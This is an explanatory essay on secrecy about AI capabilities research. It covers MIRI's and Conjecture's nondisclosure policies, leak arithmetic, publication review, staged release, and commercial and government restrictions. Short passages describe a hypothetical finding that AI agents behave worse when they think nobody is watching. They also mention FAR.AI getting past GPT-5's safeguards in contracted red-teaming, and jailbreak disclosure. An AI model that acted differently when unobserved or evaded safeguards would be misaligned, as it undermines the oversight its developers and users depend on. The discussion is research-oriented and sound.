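In December 2019 MIRI said it was making steady progress on the 2017 programme but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's 2020 update, Soares wrote that the part he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether MIRI had done the research badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong.

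Part of the trouble, Soares felt, was that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon advanced AI might arrive. When MIRI introduced the policy, it had expected a significant net gain in speed. The work's failure doesn't support that prediction, but it doesn't disprove it either, since the work might have gone even more slowly in public.

Soares didn't mention secrecy as a possible cause of the 2017 programme's failure. It could still have contributed, because outsiders might have noticed a flaw in the theory or in how MIRI was testing it if they had seen the research. Kwa got outside criticism too late on his later MIRI project. But the 2017 programme was difficult enough that it could have failed even without secrecy.

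Some staff left after the failure, while others tried to rescue the research or moved to new experiments. MIRI started to scale back its alignment work in late 2020 and 2021 and began turning to communications and governance in 2023, according to MIRI (2024). It had concluded that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent a disaster, and it now wanted governments to suspend research on frontier AI.

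In 2024 MIRI also parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which carried on the older mathematical research. MIRI (2024) said its leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with MIRI handling its funding, before deciding on a complete separation. An employee explained in the discussion that the leadership didn't have enough hope in this research to keep supporting it.

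About five years after Soares's verdict, another employee, Sabien, took a more favourable view, speaking for himself rather than MIRI. He thought the research push had been the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have meant the end of the 2017 programme or whatever came after it.

Sabien may be right, because a good bet can lose. But to judge whether MIRI's research was a good bet, one would have to know what the ideas were and why they seemed promising at the time, and the policy kept that information private.

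### Why nobody outside can tell whether secrecy helped

If nobody ever traces an advance in AI capabilities to the research MIRI withheld, that could be because MIRI kept dangerous research from spreading or because the research was never dangerous. Outsiders would see the same thing in either case.

Suppose someone is 10% confident that the withheld research contained an idea that would have sped up capabilities. If they then learn only that no such idea has surfaced, and this was equally likely whether or not the research contained one, they should still be 10% confident.

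The failure of the 2017 programme is slightly better evidence, because research that gets nowhere is less likely to contain a powerful idea. Suppose the programme had a 50% chance of failing if it contained such an idea and a 90% chance if it didn't. After hearing that it failed, the same person should be

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 6%

confident. The numbers are invented, but they show why the failure doesn't settle the question. A project can fail to make AI safe and still produce something useful to the people making it more powerful.

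MIRI's public papers reveal little about the research it kept internal. In 2020 the institute warned that they were unrepresentative of its research as a whole. The policy also made them a biased sample, since MIRI published what it thought was safe to publish. Readers who find nothing dangerous in them learn mainly about MIRI's judgement of what to release.

A dangerous idea might not have stayed secret for long, because someone else could have discovered it. If another group had the same idea two years later, MIRI's silence would have delayed the harm by two years at most. Outsiders wouldn't know that MIRI had the idea first, and MIRI could tell them only by revealing what it had kept secret.

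MIRI could make the record more informative by letting a few trusted outsiders read the old results, or by publishing any that no longer seem risky. An idea that looked dangerous in 2018 may look harmless now that developers have spent years improving a different approach. The old results would show how often MIRI's first fears had been excessive, though not what would have happened if it had published them at the time.

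### Whether the rule still applies

The policy outlasted the 2017 programme. Bird Concept and colleagues record that Kwa was at MIRI until September 2023, so the institute was still keeping at least some alignment research private more than four years after it announced the policy.

Since then, MIRI has had much less research to keep private. It now describes alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities. Sabien wrote around the end of 2025 that MIRI had adopted its closed-by-default stance years earlier, for fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. Neither statement makes clear whether the policy still covers the remaining alignment research.

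The 2018 policy doesn't keep MIRI's main work private. In 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published research on how to catch developers who secretly train AI across many sites during an international pause, and on how to stop information leaking out of a data centre that its users don't trust. MIRI's updates from October 2026 also deal with policy and public communication. None of this breaks the 2018 rule, which always allowed releases that had a specific safety benefit, and a proposal for an international agreement can only help if the officials who would negotiate it can read it.

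## Sorting projects into secret, private and public: Conjecture's policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company formed in London in March 2022, published a policy on 29 July 2022 that kept some projects secret even from most of its own staff. MIRI's 2018 rule had kept research inside the institute, but its researchers could still discuss ideas with one another.

Conjecture trained and experimented on large language models and expected some employees to discover ways of making AI more capable while they studied alignment. It published its policy so that outsiders could hold it to the rules and other groups could copy or improve them. The policy was mainly meant to prevent accidental leaks. Conjecture left protection against spies to separate security rules.

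### Five presumed infohazards

The policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards AGI, so it did not cover facts that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture listed code, techniques and theories for training networks faster as examples of presumed infohazards. It also listed the fact that it had used, built or deployed a published technique of this kind, or was interested in doing so.

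The fifth is probably the easiest to reveal by accident. An employee who asks a stranger at a conference whether a published shortcut works on large models reveals that Conjecture may be interested in it.

In the fourth example, Conjecture would hide that it had deployed a faster training method. The policy controlled who knew about such a method but did not stop the company from using it.

All five examples are about training networks faster. The list doesn't include agent software or reinforcement learning environments, which can also speed up capabilities. A broader default partly made up for this. Conjecture wanted staff to start any new project as a secret if it could "conceivably lead to capabilities progress", which would cover a good deal of alignment research on large models.

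### Levels, lists and a coordinator

Conjecture gave each project one of three *disclosure levels*, which determined who could know about it.

| Level | Who may know | How someone new is told | How it moves towards publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Specific people, inside or outside the company | The project leader and members discuss the person, and the coordinator can veto | Every member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
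| Private | Members of particular groups, such as all of Conjecture or another safety organization | A member explains the restrictions to the person and tells colleagues at Conjecture | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | No procedure | Already public |

Staff applied these levels to whole projects or code repositories where possible, rather than to single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. But harmless material then becomes secret if it belongs to the same project as something dangerous. Conjecture also advised staff to avoid the private level when they could, since its boundaries were vague.

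Every secret or private project needed an *access document*, a written list of who knew about the project and what they could tell other people. Only members could open it. For a secret project, all the members had to agree on each fact they could mention, and even those facts became private rather than public. People who left a project stayed on a separate list, since they still knew the secret. Conjecture admitted that the document was a small security risk. It otherwise asked staff to discuss secret and private projects aloud rather than in writing.

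Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its "infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. His co-founders Gabriel Alfour and Sid Black were next in line for the role, in that order, followed by a fourth colleague. The coordinator answered questions about what staff could share and helped choose each project's level. Conjecture also thought that whoever ran the company needed to know everything it was working on and everything it had deliberately chosen not to pursue.

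Any employee could ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Anyone could also propose changing its level later. The policy discouraged making a project more secret, because nobody can take back public information and a sudden attempt to hide it may attract attention. Whoever proposed this had to justify it. If the coordinator agreed, the team would, where feasible, tell everyone who already had access about the change and ask them to read the policy.

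Conjecture asked staff and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that repeated the policy, and it promised to dismiss anyone who broke the rules on purpose, including senior leaders. It treated honest mistakes leniently so that people would report them quickly. The coordinator decided whether a leak was deliberate and had to explain the decision to the people who shared the secret. If Leahy was accused, Alfour would decide, perhaps with help from outside reviewers. Employees who didn't know the secret had no way to check whether either man had judged fairly.

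### The leak arithmetic

Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know. If each person keeps a secret with probability *p*, and people leak independently of one another, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is

*pⁿ*

Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The table adds a group of five.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Five people all keep it | Thirty people all keep it |
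|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

If each person who knows a secret has a 95% chance of keeping it, five people will probably keep it, but the whole company probably won't. The private level looks weak by this measure, since a private project may be open to everyone at Conjecture and to another organization.

Dividing knowledge does more to limit how much leaks than to prevent leaks altogether. Suppose 30 people work on six secret projects, five to a project, and each person has a 95% chance of keeping what they know secret. Each project has a 77% chance of staying secret, but the chance that all six do is 0.77^6, or about 21%, the same as if everyone knew everything. But if everyone knows all six secrets and anyone who leaks reveals them all, about 4.7 projects leak on average, compared with about 1.4 if each person knows only one.

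The formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, which is unlikely among colleagues who share training, habits and social circles. If they tend to be careful or careless together, a group keeps its secrets more often than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either everyone leaks or nobody does, 30 people who are each 95% reliable keep the secret 95% of the time. Conjecture's 21% may therefore be too pessimistic. But the formula also omits risks that don't depend on how many people know the secret, such as a badly protected shared folder.

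Conjecture also gave no time period for its percentages, though it noted that keeping a secret for a month is easier than keeping it for ten years. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping a secret for one year, five people have only about an 8% chance of keeping it for ten years.

Secrecy can also make people less reliable. Most of Conjecture's employees were young immigrants who socialised largely with their colleagues and spent much of that time talking about work. Conjecture warned that people who were stressed or isolated were more likely to break secrecy, particularly if their main project was secret or their trusted friends weren't allowed to know about it. Ten people who are each 95% reliable have a 60% chance of keeping a secret. If leaving out five of them makes the other five lonelier and lowers their reliability to 90%, the chance is 59%, so the smaller group is no safer.

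Conjecture considered giving everyone some open work as well, and letting people tell a trusted friend the outline of a secret project without the technical details. It didn't guarantee either, but two employees volunteered to listen to colleagues who would rather not confide in the company's leaders.

### Following one idea through the rules

Suppose a researcher on a public project is studying how neural networks store facts. She notices that some layers barely change late in training, and she suspects that engineers could stop updating them early and save a lot of computation. She wants to test this, but the experiment might produce a faster training method.

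Under the policy, a researcher with a risky idea was supposed to speak privately to her project lead or Leahy before telling the rest of her team. She could discuss an idea normally if it would help alignment and was very unlikely to advance capabilities, but if she had any doubt about whether it qualified, she was supposed to treat it as risky. Finding the same trick in an old paper didn't necessarily make it safe to discuss, because Conjecture also wanted to hide its interest in published tricks.

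The researcher asks to run the experiment as a secret project. Leahy and the project lead then discuss what the project covers, where information about it already exists, who knows about it, who should know, and whether it should be secret, private or public. They write an access document naming the researcher, the project lead, an engineer and Leahy. The researcher moves her notes to a folder that only these four can open. If she had written about the idea in a Google document that others can edit, deleting the passage wouldn't be enough, because the document's history would still contain it. The original project stays public.

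A month later the team wants help from a colleague who knows a lot about training. The researcher raises this with the project lead and then tells the other members, who can object. Leahy settles any disagreement. He can also veto a newcomer everyone else wants, but he is supposed to do this only if he knows something about the person that the others don't.

Suppose a Conjecture researcher is at a coffee meeting for alignment researchers, and a stranger describes an idea nearly the same as her project. Under the policy, she can listen and find out how far the stranger has got, but she can't talk about her own project, even if they may never meet again. If she lets something slip, she must tell the project lead and Leahy before asking the stranger to keep quiet. If somebody asks her directly whether Conjecture keeps secrets, she should say that it has an infohazard policy and explain why.

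The experiment now shows that the trick ruins the network's accuracy, which is probably safe to publish and might save other researchers time. First, all the members, including Leahy, have to agree to make the project private. Then all the members have to agree to make it public, and a strong majority of the outside reviewers must approve. Conjecture described these as separate steps and gave no direct procedure for going from secret to public, so a harmless result apparently has to go through both.

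If the trick works, the project stays secret, perhaps permanently. If the trick works so well that the original project might lead others to it, Conjecture could make the original project secret too, but it would have to assume that anything the team had already posted online would stay public.

### What readers objected to

Someone at Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, wrote a long comment that found the policy fairly thoughtful but opposed making decisions by consensus in any organization that needs to move fast. Another reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them can block that.

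The calculation is the same as for leaks. If a release needs everyone's agreement and each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, a group of three will approve it 73% of the time and a group of ten only 35% of the time. A larger group is therefore less likely to release a secret on purpose, even though it is more likely to leak one by accident. If only seven of the ten members had to agree, the release would pass 99% of the time.

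Conjecture thought leaks could be catastrophic, so it had reason to prefer unanimity, which lets the person who sees the most danger block a disclosure that the least worried person could otherwise make alone. But its rules didn't protect objectors consistently. Leahy could overrule a member who objected to telling a particular newcomer about a secret project, but not one who objected to making the project private. With his support, a team could therefore tell everyone in the company by adding them to the list one at a time, over the objection of a member who could have blocked the change from secret to private.

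The Lightcone commenter also expected outside reviewers to turn a decision that should take days into one that took months. The suggested remedy was to have reviewers agree beforehand to vote within a month. Reviewers must also learn a secret to judge it, which makes it more likely to leak. If five people know about a project and each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, adding four equally reliable reviewers lowers the chance that everyone keeps it secret from 77% to 63%. This doesn't matter if the reviewers approve publication, but if they refuse, four more people know something dangerous.

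Only Leahy knew all the secrets. The commenter thought this would make it hard for him to plan, because he couldn't discuss the company's whole strategy with anyone, and recommended that a second person know them all too. This would reduce secrecy only slightly, since adding a sixth person to a five-person project lowers its chance of staying secret from 77% to 74%. But a single careless person could do more harm, because two people rather than one could then reveal every project at once.

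In 2023, other critics of the company argued that the policy concentrated power in the chief executive. In their view, employees who saw only their own projects couldn't tell whether Conjecture as a whole was increasing the risk from AI, so they were poorly placed to object. The critics also doubted that the policy would hold up under commercial pressure, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it. A second person with full access would help with the first problem only if that person was willing to disagree with Leahy.

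A busy coordinator can also hold up research. The Lightcone commenter imagined a team that finished two months late because it couldn't find out whom it was allowed to consult, and proposed deadlines to prevent this. The coordinator would answer questions about sharing private work on the same day, decide on new members of secret projects within two days and give an opinion on changing a project's level within five working days. Another reader suggested writing approved statements in advance, so that employees could practise them instead of working out under pressure what an answer might reveal.

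The policy's most basic gap was that it didn't explain how to tell whether an idea was dangerous. One reader who had been looking for such guidance called the policy a process document. Apart from the five examples, it left the judgement to project leads and the coordinator, who would have needed something like the questions that researchers use to screen projects. Conjecture knew about part of this problem and promised to write better guidelines for choosing a project's level after trying out the policy for some months.

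### What became of the policy

A reader had asked Conjecture to report after about six months on how the policy was working. The closest it came was *a retrospective after 8 months of work*, published in November 2022. Conjecture had made the policy binding on all its employees. Many people had praised the policy, but no other organization had publicly committed to anything similar, and Conjecture knew of only one that had done so privately.

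Conjecture didn't report how many projects it had made secret, whether any later became public, or what its staff learned from following the rules. It planned to discuss the policy with the whole company and check the access documents every quarter, but it doesn't seem to have published anything from these reviews. The policy made reporting difficult, because ideally people who didn't need to know wouldn't even learn how many secret projects existed. Still, Conjecture could have said how long its decisions took, or whether the consensus rule had ever blocked a release, without revealing what any project was about.

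Conjecture wrote that most of its efforts so far had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It resolved to publish faster and in rougher form so that outsiders could criticise its work sooner, but it exempted infohazards from this change. Its secret projects would therefore not get the extra criticism it thought its other work needed.

In the same retrospective, Conjecture announced a move into products. It was finding too little money for alignment research, wished it had started on products earlier, and was setting up a separate brand for them called Lemma Labs. It promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products. Unlike the infohazard policy, this promise limited what Conjecture did with its knowledge. Two years after the company began, *2 Years* (Leahy, 2024) listed having "built state of the art language models" among the company's achievements. This suggests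 that Conjecture had reached the limit it set, but doesn't show that it broke its promise, because matching the state of the art is not the same as going beyond it.

By the end of 2024 Conjecture was openly promoting engineering methods. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, the company argued that people should treat AIs, and the workflows they build with them, as software to develop, test and maintain. It wanted to turn this into a mature field of "Cognitive Engineering". Conjecture's *Tactics* advertises the company's product for this work, which lets users build automations and review each step. The company also published tutorials on making simple games with the product.

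None of this clearly breaks the 2022 policy, whose examples all concern faster training. Software that people can inspect may well be safer, but if these methods work, they also help people get more out of existing models. In 2022, Conjecture wanted any project that could conceivably advance capabilities to start as a secret. It may have decided that the benefits of these methods justified sharing them, though outsiders can't easily tell whether they ever went through the infohazard procedure.

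A later version of the policy on the company's website still has the date July 2022, so readers can't tell when the text changed. The original named Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and the alignment researcher John Wentworth as possible outside reviewers, and said that Conjecture was contacting people. The later version still requires approval from trusted outsiders but names none. Its section on leaks still refers to a list of "Trusted Sources" above, which is no longer there. Conjecture also removed its promise to write guidelines for choosing levels, without adding any guidelines. Conjecture may have found reviewers and kept their names private, but the missing list makes it at least as likely that outside review never began.

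The text still includes the quarterly reviews. One passage now gives the order of succession by job title (chief executive, chief strategy officer, chief technology officer, then research leads), while another keeps the first names from the original version. Once people change jobs, the two lists could give different successors.

That has since become a practical question. Leahy ran the company until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that tries to prevent superintelligent AI from causing human extinction. Conjecture appears to still be operating. In mid-2026, Built In's company listing, *Conjecture*, gave it 17 employees, and the company's website described a team building language models and "Cognitive Emulation", its approach to making AI that people can understand and control.

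The policy was still online in August 2026 and still named Leahy as the coordinator with access to every secret, though staff may no longer follow it. Under the later order of succession, the new chief executive would take over that role. Leahy would still be bound by any nondisclosure agreement that outlasted his job, and each project's separate list of people who know about it but no longer work on it should now include him.

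## Reviewing papers, code and models before release

Conjecture's three levels controlled who could know about a project while it was under way. *Publication review*, which usually comes later, is an internal check of a paper, code or model for capability risk before a group releases it. Unlike people who screen proposals, reviewers can read the draft and run the code.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues note in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that AI labs have to decide how widely to share findings, methods and models. A single project can produce more than one of these. Suppose a safety team wants to know whether AI agents behave worse when they think nobody is watching. The available agents aren't capable enough for the experiment, so the team writes software that raises the share of test tasks they can finish from 25% to 40%. The team then finds that the agents do behave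 worse when they think nobody is watching. Every developer should hear about this finding, but releasing the software would also help developers build and sell better agents. If reviewers make one decision for the whole project, they have to either withhold the finding or release the software.

### What reviewers need to know

Reviewers have to work out who would use a result and what they would do with it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) also considers whether anyone could defend against harmful uses and whether other people would discover the same thing anyway. The paper is about misuse, but both questions matter for capabilities too.

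A company that learns how people get around its chatbot's safeguards can repair them. There is no such repair for a faster training method.

Secrecy also stops helping once someone else makes the same discovery. If another group is nine months from releasing similar agent software, a six-month embargo provides two thirds of the delay that permanent secrecy would, and critics eventually get to see the work. But reviewers rarely know how close other groups are, and a secretive competitor may be closer than it appears.

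### Five choices

Reviewers can choose among at least five kinds of release, and they can choose differently for the finding and the software.

| Choice | What it protects | What it gives away | What other scientists can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Nothing | The idea, the details and proof that it works | Everything |
| Leave out details | The missing parts, until someone works them out | The idea and the claim that it works | The reasoning, but they can't repeat the work exactly |
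| Delay | The result, until the release date | Everything, but later | Nothing until then |
| Share with selected groups | The result, from everyone else | The result, to those groups and anyone they tell | Everything, but only if they are in one of the groups |
| Withhold | The result, until it leaks or someone rediscovers it | Perhaps the fact that there is a secret | Nothing |

In the example, the team could describe how the agents misbehaved and leave out the software, but sceptical readers then couldn't check whether the software had encouraged the misbehaviour. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that withholding code prevents others from reproducing a result. It compares this with giving outside testers only brief access to a model and no view of its inner workings, which prevents them from confirming that the model is safe. *Expanding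 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive information that isn't central to the results. That is a good rule, but it doesn't cover the example, where the sensitive software is central.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) compares partial disclosure to drug research. Drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects, but not how they make the drug. Similarly, the team could publish its tasks, scoring rules and failed runs, so that readers could check the experiment for mistakes without getting better agents.

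A delay is most useful when somebody will do something with the time. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, describes one such case in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. It tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and got past all of the safeguards that acted in real time. OpenAI dealt with the weakness before launch, and FAR.AI planned to publish more about the tests after a disclosure period. But researchers who find such weaknesses without a contract may have nobody to tell. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that they have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. (Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive.)

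Sharing work with only a few groups can give defenders time to prepare. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to uncover serious security flaws, only to a small group of organizations for this reason. The team in the example could give its software to two other testing groups, which could repeat the experiment and publish whether they got the same result. That is probably its best choice, although everyone else would have to trust the groups it picked.

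MIRI withheld its research by default, and some AI company employees now want to withhold models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt their most capable internal models can be released safely. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but does much less to limit capabilities, because the company can still use the model to help build the next one.

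It is hard to say how much checking the field loses through restricted releases, because so little checking happens now. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as about 28%. Only one of the ten met his standard for transparency, so other scientists may have wanted to check the rest but lacked the material.

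### GPT-2's staged release

The best-known early attempt at a cautious release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first withheld the trained weights (the learned numbers needed to run a model) of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce convincing fake reviews, comments and news. It called this a "staged release" and an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public.

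Shevlane and Dafoe thought the AI community was borrowing too much from computer security, where publishing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers. They saw no reason to assume the same about AI research. A software maker can fix its program, but newspaper readers can't install anything that protects them from convincing fake articles.

Staged release is also better at preventing misuse than spillover. A developer can watch how people use a small model and hold back a larger one if they misuse it. But other developers may learn from the small model that the approach works and train larger versions themselves.

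Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* later drew on views from across the research community to make six recommendations for limiting harm from malicious use, accidents and other unintended consequences of publishing novel research. This aim is much broader than preventing capability gains, and a paper could meet it while still helping AI companies train their next models.

### Procedures that groups have published

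Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, has described its procedure twice. In the original version, Apollo Research (2023) warned that its insights into how AIs work might speed up AI progress without a proportional gain in safety. It therefore adopted "differential publishing", sharing each project as widely as seemed safe. It used the same three levels as Conjecture and made every new project secret at first. The director and whoever had proposed the project chose its level, sometimes with a member of the security team. Apollo reviewed projects at every stage and widened access in small steps. It also promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe. Unlike Conjecture, Apollo didn't require everyone's consent for a release, but it said it might later give trusted outsiders a say.

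The current version, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), keeps the strictest level as the default and still requires an argument for relaxing it. It adds that Apollo redacts sensitive information from its publications. But it no longer says who decides, and it describes the danger only as research reaching "certain parties", which could include ordinary engineers at AI companies or mean only criminals and hostile states. Apollo may still review its work for capabilities spillover, but the new text doesn't say so.

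METR has a more detailed system, but it mainly protects what AI developers and others tell METR in private. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the system's six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They also avoid confirming that they *don't* have access to a model, because an outsider could then work out by elimination which models they do have access to. New employees practise answering awkward questions, much as one reader had recommended to Conjecture, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

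METR eventually publishes much of its work on its own methods, tasks and infrastructure, and its agents are already public. In its account of its rules, METR doesn't describe checking whether this work could speed up progress in AI capabilities, though it may check this under another policy.

The companies that METR tests can also act as reviewers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence it used. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. A company needs to stop evaluators from revealing its training methods, but the same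 power could let it remove an embarrassing result.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because its work is sensitive. According to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, it shares findings with key policymakers. In June 2026, UK AISI announced that it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. It therefore uses several of the five choices, but these statements don't explain how it chooses among them.

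FAR.AI doesn't appear to have published a general review procedure, though its handling of the GPT-5 tests is an example of one decision. Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish capabilities research, has said that it doesn't consider any research area automatically safe to release. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal procedure for difficult cases, which it doesn't seem to have made public.

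### A review that outsiders could inspect

Navaie proposes a procedure that would leave a public record. Its committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an external expert. When the subject is proprietary, companies could replace the expert with their own safety team, but any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer.

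To restrict a piece of work, the committee would have to write down:

- who could misuse it, how and on what scale;
- how plausible and how serious the harm is;
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it;
- how widely the group will share the work;
- when, or under what condition, it will reconsider.

A missing answer would count against the restriction. The members would then sign a public entry listing the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, where at least half the members had no part in making it.

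For the agent software, the committee might write that companies could use it to improve their products, that redaction would make it useless to other testers, and that two testing groups should get copies. The committee could also promise to reconsider once public software worked equally well. Navaie puts the burden of proof on the person who wants secrecy, unlike Apollo, which expects the person who wants to share to make the case.

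The form needs changes to cover spillover. Its questions cover misuse, which doesn't include an engineer using a published technique to train a better chatbot. The public entry could also draw attention to a secret, especially if a small laboratory reports that it has restricted a new training method.

### Commercial secrecy at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals and that certain papers had to wait six months.

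The reports show how commercial secrecy can resemble caution about capabilities. One researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". The transformer is the network design Google published in 2017, which other companies used to build today's language models. A safety group might also have wanted to withhold such a paper, but Google's reason would have been that its competitors benefited.

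Caution is a weaker explanation for why DeepMind withheld other papers. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind held back comparisons that made its Gemini models look bad and sometimes blocked papers about flaws in other companies' systems to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These papers could have warned users, and a poor test score does little to help anyone train a stronger model.

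DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research, but acknowledged the change. It described its policy as a balance between advancing AI research and protecting strategic and competitive interests, and didn't claim that the new rules were a safety measure. The rules may still slow the spread of capabilities to rivals, though Google can use the withheld methods itself.

OpenAI has faced a related complaint about its economic research. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the start of a Wired report in which four anonymous sources said the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, now works at METR,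 according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. If the sources are right, capability risk can't explain the reluctance, because forecasts of job losses don't help anyone train a better model.

Publishing little is weak evidence that an AI company is worried about safety, since many AI companies publish little without claiming to be cautious. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports on a study by the Stanford scientist John Ioannidis of all 317 AI companies that had reached a valuation above $1 billion while private. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, though the study didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where AI companies often announce their work. Commenting on the study, the AI researcher Nur Ahmed said that drug companies can protect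 published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosure.

### Telling the two motives apart

An outsider can learn most from results that the two motives would treat differently.

| Result | A group worried about capabilities | A company protecting its business |
|---|---|---|
| A much faster training method | Withholds it | Withholds it |
| A weakness in its own model's safeguards | Publishes it once there is a fix | May withhold it |
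| A test on which a rival does better | Publishes it | May withhold it |
| A safety method that adds little capability but attracts customers | Publishes it | May withhold it |
| Evidence that AI will cost people their jobs | Publishes it | May withhold it |

Withholding a training method isn't evidence of motive, because both groups would do it. The reports about DeepMind and OpenAI are more informative because they describe unflattering results that a group worried only about capabilities would have published. But these reports rely heavily on anonymous and former employees, who may have seen only part of the reasoning or had other complaints.

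Secrecy is also better evidence of caution when it costs the company sales. A company loses sales when it restricts a finished model to a few organizations, but not when it hides a training method from competitors. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is therefore better evidence of caution than its silence about training, though the evidence is of caution about cyberattacks rather than the speed of AI progress.

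The timing of a restriction's end can also suggest the motive behind it. Once rivals have a method, a company protecting its lead has little reason to keep it secret, and neither does a cautious group if those rivals were the danger. But if a company releases a paper as soon as the related product goes on sale, even though the capability risk hasn't changed, its motive was probably commercial. DeepMind's six-month wait, as reported, was fixed and didn't depend on any danger having passed.

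Outsiders could judge companies' publication decisions better if they knew what had been withheld. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders compares OpenAI's selective publication with that of drug companies, which for decades didn't publish failed trials. Drug companies now have to register many trials before they begin, so outsiders can notice when results never appear. A public register of AI research would reveal which ideas a company considers promising, but an auditor could keep a private one. The auditor would record the reason for each restriction when the company imposed it, and could later publish how many were for safety, how many were for business reasons and how many unflattering results were never published.

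Until something like that exists, most of the evidence will come from people who have worked inside the companies, so their contracts matter. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause in some British DeepMind contracts that forbids criticism of Google for life. In autumn 2026, after staff protested, an executive told them that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and the company removed the lifetime restriction for new employees but didn't change existing contracts. British law protects certain disclosures in the public interest, but a researcher who wants to say that managers suppressed an embarrassing paper may not be sure that this qualifies.

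### Review by governments

A government could review research before release, and unlike a company, it has no product to protect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organizations submit their results to an outside authority, which would check them for restricted research before publication. US law already treats information about designing nuclear weapons as secret from the start, and it lets the government block the publication of patent applications that threaten national security.

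The authority might use automated classifiers to save time. Suppose it receives 10,000 papers, 100 of which contain restricted research, and its classifier correctly labels 95% of the restricted papers and 95% of the rest. The classifier would flag 95 restricted papers and 495 others, leaving human reviewers with 590 papers to read instead of 10,000, and it would miss five restricted papers. A real classifier might do much worse because, according to the proposal itself, the field has no strong basis for predicting how a given input to AI development will affect what models can do.

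In 2026 the US government began reviewing some models, with much less preparation. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Sherwood News reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. Hashim writes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that later that month the government reportedly told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet and to seek approval for each early customer. Officials worried about cyberattacks and national security, but Hashim notes that they had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release. Anthropic could still withdraw Fable 5 days after its release, unlike a paper or a downloaded model, because customers used it through Anthropic's own systems.

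## How past predictions of spillover turned out: interpretability and RLHF

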